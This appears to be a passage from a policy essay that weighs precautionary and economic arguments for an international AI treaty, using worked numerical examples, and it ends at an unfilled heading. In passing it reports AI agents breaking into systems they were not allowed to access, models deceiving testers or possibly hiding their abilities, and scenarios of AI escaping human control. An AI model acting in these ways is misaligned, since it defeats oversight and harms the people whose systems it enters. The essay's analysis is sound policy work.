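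Steel objects that these conditions describe an easy decision. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and prevents a possible catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it, and Gardiner's version gives little guidance once the precaution requires a large sacrifice. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that any one rule could capture precaution, citing the varied practices that navigators use to keep ships safe.

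*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for favouring worst-case reasoning. People may think that nobody can give the outcomes precise probabilities and that it is wise to assume unfavourable probabilities. Or they may think that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The difference would matter if forecasters agreed on, say, a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe. That agreement would undermine a treaty argument based on missing probabilities, but not one based on giving disasters extra weight.

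### Do Gardiner's conditions hold for AI?

The most drastic published proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The book's draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, puts their remedy into legal language. H is the death of all people. R is a ban on developing superintelligence and on anything that "materially" advances towards it, including any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest recent runs.

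K is unusual in this draft, which expresses little doubt about the harm and cites uncertainty about "when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence) as the reason for stopping well short of it. This threshold uncertainty is a good reason to keep a wide margin, but only for someone who already believes that crossing the threshold would be harmful. Most governments do not believe this, so they would also need a precautionary argument about the harm itself.

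Suppose H is AI that escapes human control and kills a large part of humanity, and R is a cap that holds new models at about today's level while people keep using existing ones.

The condition about probabilities largely holds. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. We have no past cases to show which group is closer to the truth. But a government that trusts even the lower figure doesn't need maximin. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million, so ordinary cost–benefit analysis could justify a good deal of precaution. Sunstein calls this "bounded" uncertainty, in which people can't agree on a probability but can agree on a floor or a ceiling. Gardiner's version matters most to people who don't trust the floor either.

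The condition about unacceptable outcomes clearly holds for this H. It would fail for many other harms that people attribute to AI, such as lost jobs, which societies have accepted before in exchange for growth.

The argument is weakest on the condition about gains. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also forfeit "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A defender of the cap could reply that it takes away nothing people have now, so the secured minimum is today's world, but that will not satisfy someone with a disease that better AI might help to cure. The economist Jonathan Aldred makes a stronger argument about precaution in general, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for the risk of them. Anyone who considers extinction such an outcome can count the condition as met, but this is a moral judgement on which governments disagree.

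The cap must also secure the minimum. In Gardiner's example, nobody who picks option B gets shot, but a country that accepts a cap on AI may still suffer the catastrophe if another country ignores the cap. The worst case under the treaty could then be as bad as the worst case without it, and maximin would rank the two equally. For a state deciding by this rule, the case for signing therefore depends partly on the quality of verification.

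States would give up fewer of AI's benefits if they banned only attempts to build superintelligence and let ordinary progress continue. But this narrower ban works only if they can tell the two apart, which they can't do reliably under threshold uncertainty.

### When precaution condemns the precaution

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that they contradict themselves. A rule that requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment also forbids that regulation, because regulation has possible risks of its own. For example, a cap on AI might delay a vaccine or give a military advantage to a state that cheats, so the rule would forbid both imposing the cap and going without one.

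One reply is that hardly anyone defends such a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Some defenders also set a minimum standard of evidence. Steel thinks such a standard isn't enough, because the precaution's own side effects may meet it too.

Steel's solution is to require proportionality, meaning that a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. Steel divides this into two tests. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. To apply these tests, decision-makers first define H as failing to meet some safety target, then pick the least demanding K that doesn't lead the principle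 to recommend against the precaution it is meant to justify. Steel gives the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as an example of an action that the principle cannot justify if no version of it can recommend the action consistently.

The draft treaty has trouble applying precaution consistently. It provides for "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI development, and its annotations compare the building of superintelligence by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An airstrike on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, which would also kill a large part of humanity. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out frontier AI, it also rules out enforcing the treaty with such an airstrike. Requiring stronger evidence doesn't help, because the path from an airstrike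 to nuclear war is better understood than the path from AI to extinction.

The drafters could argue that the threat of force would make its use unlikely, and they may be right. But that argument relies on probabilities, so they would have to compare the chance of war with the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a principle for deep uncertainty was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary. It would be easier to pass Steel's test by changing R. A treaty that relied on inspections and trade restrictions would have drawbacks, but probably none in the same class as the harm it was meant to prevent.

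The philosopher Martin Peterson makes a more formal version of the objection. He claims to have proved that any serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Alan Randall, an economist who defends precaution, replies that Peterson assumes people have a complete list of outcomes and know at least their relative likelihoods, which is more than they know in the situations the principle is meant for. Stewart (2025) continues the debate in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

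### Any imaginable catastrophe

The bare possibility of a catastrophe is not enough to justify a remedy, however bad the catastrophe would be. Manson calls the opposite view the "catastrophe principle" and compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. The standard reply to Pascal is that there might equally be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, advanced AI might be the only thing that can stop some future plague, in which case limiting it would be the catastrophic choice. The imagined catastrophes on the two sides cancel out, so the principle gives no guidance on whether to limit AI.

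Defenders of precaution mostly accept this and raise K. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, finds that all scholars working on it seem to agree that the threat must be realistic rather than far-fetched. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a plausible threat should, for example, fit what scientists already know, resemble things that have happened, or follow from a theory that explains other facts, but he doesn't require it to be probable. Turner and Hartzell warn against raising K too far, since a rule that demands solid evidence will not apply in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

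By Resnik's standard, an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and damages other people's systems is a realistic threat, because agents have already broken into systems they were not supposed to access. Extinction is harder to classify. Some of the steps towards it have precedents, such as deceiving testers or attacking well-protected software, but outside a laboratory no system has yet resisted a determined effort to shut it down. The possibility of a future plague that only AI can stop also has some support, since AI already helps with drug design, but nobody has given a good reason to think that nothing else would work. The two possibilities therefore don't simply cancel out, although comparing them depends on judgement.

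The phrase "cannot rule out" is a poor K by the same standard, because it applies to every technology and so can't distinguish frontier AI from a new kind of battery. Developers who used it in 2025 and 2026 also had positive evidence that their models did markedly better on dangerous tasks than earlier ones. A treaty would do better to name that kind of evidence as its trigger.

### Who has to prove what

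In most countries, a company may release a new product unless the government can show it is dangerous. Many advocates of precaution want to reverse this burden of proof, so that the company must show the product is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, puts the burden on the proponent of an activity. Yoshua Bengio's proposal to license frontier AI would do the same.

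A reversed burden of proof can come with any standard of proof, and the standard matters as much as who has to meet it. Critics often assume that the developer would have to prove safety with certainty and that this would end all innovation, but drug companies regularly meet a demanding standard without having to prove safety with certainty.

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests of 20 new models show that 2 are dangerous and 12 are safe enough, but are inconclusive for the other 6, one of which is in fact dangerous. If the government bears the burden, 18 models go ahead, including the dangerous one. If the developers bear it, only 12 go ahead, and the 6 that wait include 5 harmless ones. Better tests would leave fewer models undecided, so it would matter less who bears the burden.

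Reversing the burden also changes who pays for the evidence. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing country may require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. A similar rule for AI would suit the many countries that have no staff able to test a frontier model, though they would still need people who could recognise a bad assessment. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden instead. Those who want to regulate an activity would have to present some evidence that it could do serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would have to provide certain information about it to get it approved.

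The draft treaty reverses the burden of proof more completely than a licence would. It presumes that any AI development that breaks its limits without authorisation from its proposed international agency is an attempt to build superintelligence. A developer cannot overturn this presumption by showing that its aims were harmless. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, however, the developer must report its plans in advance, and the run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency therefore has to act to stop the run, although it can extend the deadline as often as it likes.

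### The decision to sign

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) developed a method for writing down what a decision-maker needs to understand before approving an AI system. They tried it on a fictional robotics company and then, as a stress test, on a government deciding whether to sign the treaty proposed in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They framed the government's decision as the book does, without endorsing its conclusions.

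On that framing, if a government wrongly refuses to sign, the result is human extinction. If it wrongly agrees to halt development, the country forgoes economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't sign or don't comply. Barrett and colleagues also say that both choices look reversible, since a country that signs could later withdraw, and one that doesn't could sign later.

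A government can make the second kind of reversal, signing later, only if the catastrophe hasn't happened yet, and nobody knows how long that leaves. Leaving a treaty doesn't fully reverse the decision to sign either, because the country can't recover the lost years of research. The framing also omits the case in which the treaty is signed and fails, so that its members bear its burdens and a secret project causes the catastrophe anyway. A government that considered only the two listed errors would overestimate the benefit of signing.

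Barrett and colleagues break the book's argument into four claims, all of which must be true for it to hold. The claims are that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that its goals will not be compatible with human survival, that it will overpower human oversight, and that the first lethal failure will be final. Someone who gave each claim an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the probability of all four at about 6% (0.5⁴). Although that makes the conclusion unlikely, 6% is an alarmingly high risk of extinction, so a critic can't defeat a precautionary argument just by making every step look doubtful.

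The case for the treaty also needs the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues say the book argues these two claims "far less fully". In Manson's terms, the first four claims concern H and K, while these two concern R. I expect critics would make a stronger case by attacking these two, because the size of the catastrophe is no reason to sign a treaty that would not work.

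The kinds of evidence that can support any of this depend on whether the system exists and whether anyone can test it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish four situations.

| Situation | What can count as evidence | How far anyone can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists and testers can examine it fully | Measurements, tests and experience of using it | Directly, within a known margin of error |
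| The system exists, but testers can't cover everything it might do | Tests within limits, plus experience with similar systems | In part |
| The system doesn't exist yet but is of a known kind | Predecessors, tests of components, established theory | Only by judging the argument against precedent and theory |
| The system is unlike anything before it | Analogy, how often comparable transitions went badly, theoretical argument | Only by judging the reasoning and how experts came to agree on it |

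Today's frontier models belong in the second row and superintelligence in the fourth. The evidence for superintelligence includes experiments in which trained agents pursued the wrong goal in unfamiliar surroundings, and the theoretical argument that power is useful for almost any goal. Barrett and colleagues call such chains of evidence weak and contested, "but not absent". They advise decision-makers to examine the simplifications the argument depends on. One is that capability grows with computing power, which has been true enough so far but may not stay true all the way to superintelligence.

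Next year's models are probably in the third row. Regulators in other industries routinely license designs that nobody has built, based on earlier designs and established theory. AI developers have earlier models to draw on but little established theory, so they could make a reasonable though incomplete case that their next model will be safe. No developer could now make such a case for superintelligence. The same burden of proof would therefore work as a licensing system for next year's models and as a ban on superintelligence, and the treaty would not need separate rules for each.

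## When it pays to act before learning more

A precautionary rule can permit a government to act without proof of harm, but it doesn't determine whether to act now or after another year of research. Economists have studied that choice since the 1970s. Their central result is that when one option can't be undone and better information is coming, it can be worth giving something up to keep the other options open.

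### The value of an open choice

Two papers from the same year introduced the idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied it to the development of natural areas, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, to a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who preserves a forest this year can still build the road next year, but one who builds it can't get the forest back. Option value is what it is worth to keep such a choice open until better information arrives. (Environmental economists call it quasi-option value, because they use the shorter name for something else.)

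Suppose governments must decide whether AI development should continue. If AI is safe, continuing now yields 100 units of benefit. If it is dangerous, continuing costs 1,000 units and nobody can repair the damage. Stopping for good yields 0. Governments can also pause and decide later, but the delay reduces the gain from safe AI to 90. They put the chance of danger at 2%, so continuing now is worth

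0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78.

If the pause is sure to reveal the truth, governments will continue afterwards only if AI is safe, and the pause is worth

0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 0 = 88.2.

If it reveals nothing, they will face the same odds as before and continue anyway, with less to gain:

0.98 × 90 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 68.2.

The option value of the fully informative pause is 10.2 units, the difference between 88.2 and the value of the best choice available without it.

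Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk. In the example, such a planner would compare continuing now, at 78, with continuing later, at 68.2, and see no reason to wait, because the averages leave out the chance to change course. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's result in the choices of experimental subjects who expected to learn more before choosing again.

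The effect is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices like the one in the example. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### What a pause has to reveal

Most real pauses would fall between the two extremes. If q is the chance that the pause reveals whether AI is safe, its value is 68.2 + 20q, which exceeds 78 only if q is greater than 49%. Pausing loses 9.8 units on average, because governments give up 10 units in the 98% of cases in which AI is safe. Learning the truth saves 20 units on average, by avoiding a 2% chance of losing 1,000. The case for pausing therefore depends on what governments would learn in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

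The same formula covers an imperfect test. Suppose the pause produces a test that catches a share q of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one. A test that catches 90% makes the pause worth 86.2, while one that catches 50% makes it worth 78.2, barely more than continuing. False alarms greatly weaken the case for pausing, because AI is very likely to be safe in this example. If the 90% test also flagged more than about 9% of safe systems, governments would do better not to pause for it.

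How much a pause must reveal also depends heavily on the initial chance of danger.

| Chance of danger | Continue now | Pause that reveals the truth | Pause that reveals nothing | Chance of learning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.5 | 89.6 | 84.6 | No chance is high enough |
| 1% | 89 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 99% |
| 2% | 78 | 88.2 | 68.2 | 49% |
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | 35.5 | 19% |
| 10% | −10 | 81 | 0 (stop for good) | Any chance |

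At 10%, governments that couldn't learn anything more would choose a permanent ban, so even a small prospect of good news favours a pause instead. The disagreement between someone at 1% and someone at 5% is harder to settle, because a pause with a 50% chance of revealing the truth is clearly a mistake at 1% and clearly worthwhile at 5%.

The chance of learning is high for some questions about AI. A pause of a month or two would have been long enough to settle whether Astra had the hacking ability OpenAI suspected, but even a long pause may not settle whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. There is no accepted test of whether superintelligence could be controlled. A proposal for a pause that doesn't name the experiments the pause would allow gives little reason to put q above one half.

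A pause can also be worthwhile if it makes AI safer. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. (*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models the question, partly prompted by the letter.) If such protocols reduced the danger in the example from 2% to 1%, the pause would be worth 79.1 even if nobody ever found out whether the AI had been dangerous. Without effective protocols, a six-month pause would be worth only 68.2.

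### Precaution that can't be undone

A pause may also be hard to end, though the example has so far treated only continuing as irreversible. An agreement creates an agency, some states and companies will gain from keeping the agreement in place, and research teams disperse during the pause. If a permanent pause yields 0 even when AI is safe, a pause that is sure to reveal whether AI is safe beats continuing only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 11.6%. If the pause has only a 75% chance of revealing this, the limit falls to about 6%.

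The value of a pause also depends on its length. If each further year of delay loses another 10 units, a fully informative two-year pause is worth 78.4, almost the same as continuing, and a three-year pause is worth only 68.6.

The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the warming that happens while governments wait may be irreversible. The first risk can justify waiting to cut emissions, while the second can justify cutting them sooner. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep society's options open. That general aim is hard to oppose, but a pause closes some options while it protects others, so governments still have to compare the chance of a permanent catastrophe with the chance of a permanent pause.

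### Adopting AI gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast to adopt a new technology rather than whether to continue or pause. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the new technology has become.

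Society learns simply by watching time pass. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assumes that, if so, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without one, Bayes' rule reduces the chance to

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8),

which is 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. In the numerical example, half the sectors that have switched would be stuck after a disaster, with damages of one to five times their output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

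If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because its damage grows faster too and because a short delay in reaching a very rich future matters little. At the example's 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that grows at rate g is worth 1/(0.04 − g) times its current annual size, which is 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. Much of the result therefore comes from setting growth very close to the discount rate, and the model breaks down if growth rises above the discount rate. The result also reverses when damages are small compared with the technology's output, so that faster growth justifies faster adoption.

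In the model, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set sector by sector would correct this. Barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen would be simpler and would at least help. An agreement on the use of AI could follow the same pattern, but the pattern would be harder to apply to training, because a general-purpose AI model is available to every sector once it exists.

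### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information arrives at the same rate no matter how little anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and shows how much their conclusions depend on it. In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption, so the planner learns nothing in that period without adopting some AI.

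Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Let b be the benefit per period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. A planner who can't learn should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below b/d. One who learns through use should accept a chance of up to

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its algebra gives a plus.) With b = 100, d = 1,100 and δ = 0.9, harmful AI causes a net loss of 1,000 in each period of full use, as in the pause example. The limit is then 9% without learning and 16% with it. A planner who sees a 15% chance that AI is harmful should therefore adopt it despite an expected loss in the first period, because learning whether it is harmful is worth more than that loss.

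If adoption is irreversible, learning through use can make partial adoption the best choice. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the danger at 7% should adopt AI at about 68% of full scale in the first period, compared with 100% if there were nothing to learn. A planner who puts it at 10% should adopt AI at about 44%, compared with none. At 2%, the figure in the pause example, the planner should adopt it fully at once.

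Some harms fit Gans's assumption better than Acemoglu and Lensman's. A laboratory can measure whether a model writes good essays, but it can't easily measure how the model will affect a generation of students, because teachers and students will change how they work. By contrast, testers can observe a model's hacking ability before anyone else uses it.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a 2024 article for a general audience, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Whether they would work depends on whether a smaller release does less damage. Suppose governments in the pause example release AI at a tenth of full scale, and this trial is certain to reveal whether the AI is dangerous. Safe AI then yields 91, because a tenth of the benefit arrives without delay. If dangerous AI does a tenth of the damage, 100 units, the trial is worth 87.2, and a pause is better only if its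 chance of revealing the truth is above 95%. But if one escaped system can do all the damage, the trial is worth only 69.2, and continuing at full scale is better. Small trials are therefore much better suited to testing for job losses and misinformation than for loss of control, the harm that most worries supporters of a treaty.

Gans considers a single planner. When there are many countries, each can learn from the others' mistakes, so too few may volunteer to go first. An international agreement could help, even without restraining anyone, by dividing the trials among countries and sharing the results.

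### How much risk growth is worth

The pause example assumes that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as success is good. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what that ratio should be when the catastrophe is extinction and the benefit is economic growth. In the first of his two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. The ratio of growth to risk is therefore 10, and society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption.

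As people grow richer, an extra year of life gains value relative to extra consumption. How quickly depends on γ, which measures how fast additional consumption loses its appeal. Society should stop using AI when the value of a year of life reaches 10, the ratio of growth to annual risk. If γ is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. This reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, after four and a half years and a 4% chance of extinction. If AI carries a 2% annual risk instead, the ratio is 5, which is below today's value of 6, and society shouldn't use AI at all.

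The second model treats extinction as a one-time risk at the moment of adoption, and calculates the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit anyone. Longer lives justify far more risk. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can weigh those extra years directly against the years they risk losing.

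These cut-offs imply very different ratios for the pause example. With 10% growth alone, extinction is about twice as bad as success is good if γ is close to 1, 19 times as bad if γ is 2, and 52 times as bad if γ is 3. If the median expert's 3% estimate from the 2022 forecasting tournament were a one-time risk, it would be worth taking in Jones's model with γ at 2 but not with γ at 3. The superforecasters' 0.38% would be worth taking in both cases.

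Jones chose the annual risks for illustration. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree. It does not include learning, although Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk falls. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, an online extension of the paper, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025, corrected code for the extension showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

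### When nobody can give the odds

All these calculations require a probability of disaster. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the unknown probabilities could outweigh everything else in the calculation. He called this result the "dismal theorem". It concerns fat tails, which are probabilities that fall only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Earthquake sizes have fat tails, unlike people's heights. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, if earthquakes were distributed like heights, the 2011 earthquake in Japan would have been the equivalent of a woman 20 feet tall.

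Suppose the 2% chance of danger in the pause example covers catastrophes of many sizes, with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, 0.5% of losing 2,000, 0.25% of losing 4,000 and so on. Each size adds 10 units to the expected loss, so the first ten add 100, more than the 98 units governments can expect to gain by continuing. The full sum is infinite. If the probability instead started at 1.8% and fell tenfold with each doubling of the loss, the total chance of danger would still be 2%, but the expected loss would be only 22.5 units.

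Weitzman claims that ordinary learning can't be relied on to tell these cases apart. Data come mostly from ordinary events, so they are little help in estimating how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes become more extreme, and anyone who allows for error in that estimate must give extreme outcomes more weight. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) quotes the claim that exposure to such a catastrophe "can never be fully learned away".

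Taken literally, this is a poor argument for a pause. If the expected loss is still infinite after the pause, continuing will be just as unacceptable then, so governments should stop for good. And if stopping also has a fat tail, the calculation can't rank the options.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but his paper *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which concern both the shape of the uncertainty and how averse society is to risk. One way to avoid its conclusion is to put a ceiling on the loss, as Jones does by giving extinction a finite value. With a ceiling of 8,000 units, the expected loss in the fat-tailed example is 50, and continuing is worth 48. But each doubling of the ceiling adds another 10 to the expected loss, so governments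 would have to agree on how bad the worst case could be, and they have no data on that either.

Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than their dispute suggests. Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the argument than to its technicalities, and Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost–benefit analysis applies. Weitzman's useful point for AI is that limiting the worst outcome can matter more than refining the estimate of the average. If a reliable emergency shutdown reduced the largest possible loss from 64,000 units to 8,000, the value of continuing would rise from 18 to 48, even if nobody learned more about the odds.

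## The dispute over which response the uncertainty justifies

People who follow AI closely disagree about how likely a disaster is, how much governments would learn by waiting and how hard it would be to end a pause. They can therefore agree that nobody understands frontier models well and still recommend anything from a worldwide ban to no binding agreement. Most of their proposals fall into five overlapping groups.

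| Response | The mistake its supporters most want to avoid |
|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence now | Building a system that nobody can control |
| Agree now on limits that start if models reach set capabilities | Slowing useful AI for a danger that never appears, or meeting the danger without a plan |
| Require disclosure and outside testing before setting limits | Fixing rules in law that miss the real risks |
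| Make society better able to withstand AI failures and attacks | Reorganising the world around a forecast that proves wrong |
| Avoid binding international limits | Losing the lead to a rival, or giving one authority control of AI |

### Prohibiting superintelligence before a warning arrives

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argues that developers can't explain how their present systems work and have no foreseeable way to control a far more capable one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published on the day of the Security Council meeting in September, Miotti urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

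Supporters of a ban don't expect testing to protect anyone. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), which Miotti co-wrote, points out that no test can show that an AI lacks a capability. Testers also have to run the agent and give it access to a computer, so testing can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. Many of the agents involved were still in training, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have stopped them.

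The incident is good evidence that testing and training need tighter security. The fact that tests can't prove a model lacks an ability is weaker support for a ban than its supporters need, because tests did reveal the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and Astra. Testing would give no warning only if a model went from apparently harmless to uncontrollable between one round of tests and the next, or hid its abilities from the testers. Either could happen, but neither follows from this limit on what tests can prove.

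The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, is unsure when superhuman AI will arrive but confident about what would follow. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. If it arrives this decade, they expect an unprecedented catastrophe. For people with these beliefs, losing some years of progress to an unnecessary ban is far less bad than the catastrophe that could follow if a necessary ban were missing.

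Miotti also argues that governments could enforce a ban if they act soon. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to make them, and the largest data centres are visible in satellite images. Within a few years, however, better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence possible with so few resources that monitoring would fail. This is a reason to hurry, but it also limits what a ban on large data centres can achieve. If algorithms kept improving under the treaty, a lasting ban would also have to restrict research, which satellites can't detect.

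Critics also ask what a ban would cover. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Waiting for proof that a system is superintelligent will leave a ban too late, but listing traits in order to act earlier may outlaw ordinary products.

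### Agreeing now on limits that start later

An if-then commitment specifies in advance what must happen if a model reaches a given capability, called a tripwire, so it doesn't require a ban on today's models. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example about chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person without specialist training a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions must wait until it can. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might serve as tripwires.

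Karnofsky presents conditional limits, which take effect only if a model crosses a tripwire, as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never. A hypothetical example shows why both might sign. Suppose a limit imposes a burden of 50 units once it takes effect. Someone who sees a 5% chance that any model will cross the tripwire expects a burden of 2.5 units from a conditional limit, compared with 50 from an immediate one. Someone who sees a 90% chance thinks the limit will very probably take effect.

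The compromise depends on tests that can detect when a model reaches the tripwire, and the two sides have less to agree on when those tests are less reliable. If the tests miss half of the dangerous models, the pessimist puts the chance that a dangerous model escapes the limit at 45%. Karnofsky's remedy is to leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. But if the buffer catches every dangerous model and also triggers the limit in 30% of the cases in which no model is dangerous, the optimist's expected loss rises from 2.5 units to about 17.

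Anthropic tried if-then commitments for more than two years in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the policy, joined the company in 2025 and is married to its president. When Anthropic (2026) published a third version of the policy in February, it reported that the commitments had pushed it to build better safeguards and that other companies had adopted similar policies. It had also found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

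Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade governments. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic's new policy replaced some hard commitments with public goals, and separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

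*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the British research organisation GovAI, describes another justification for the change. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have obliged Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) doubts that companies are more likely to agree to a conditional pause than to an ordinary one, because a conditional pause requires them to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which they tend not to do.

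Supporters of a ban go further. After *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggested an international version of if-then commitments, one reader summarised it as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, argues that a cautious person in 2020 would have chosen deceptive behaviour by AI as a reason to stop, and that models have since shown it without prompting a pause. The example suggests that people become used to behaviour they would once have treated as a warning, though it doesn't show that companies break their promises, because nobody made that commitment.

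Triggers have sometimes caused delays. In August 2026, Bilge reports, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It had just said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A treaty could extend such a pause to competitors, which would remove one of Anthropic's objections to stopping alone, but it would not make ambiguous evidence clearer.

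### Building the evidence first

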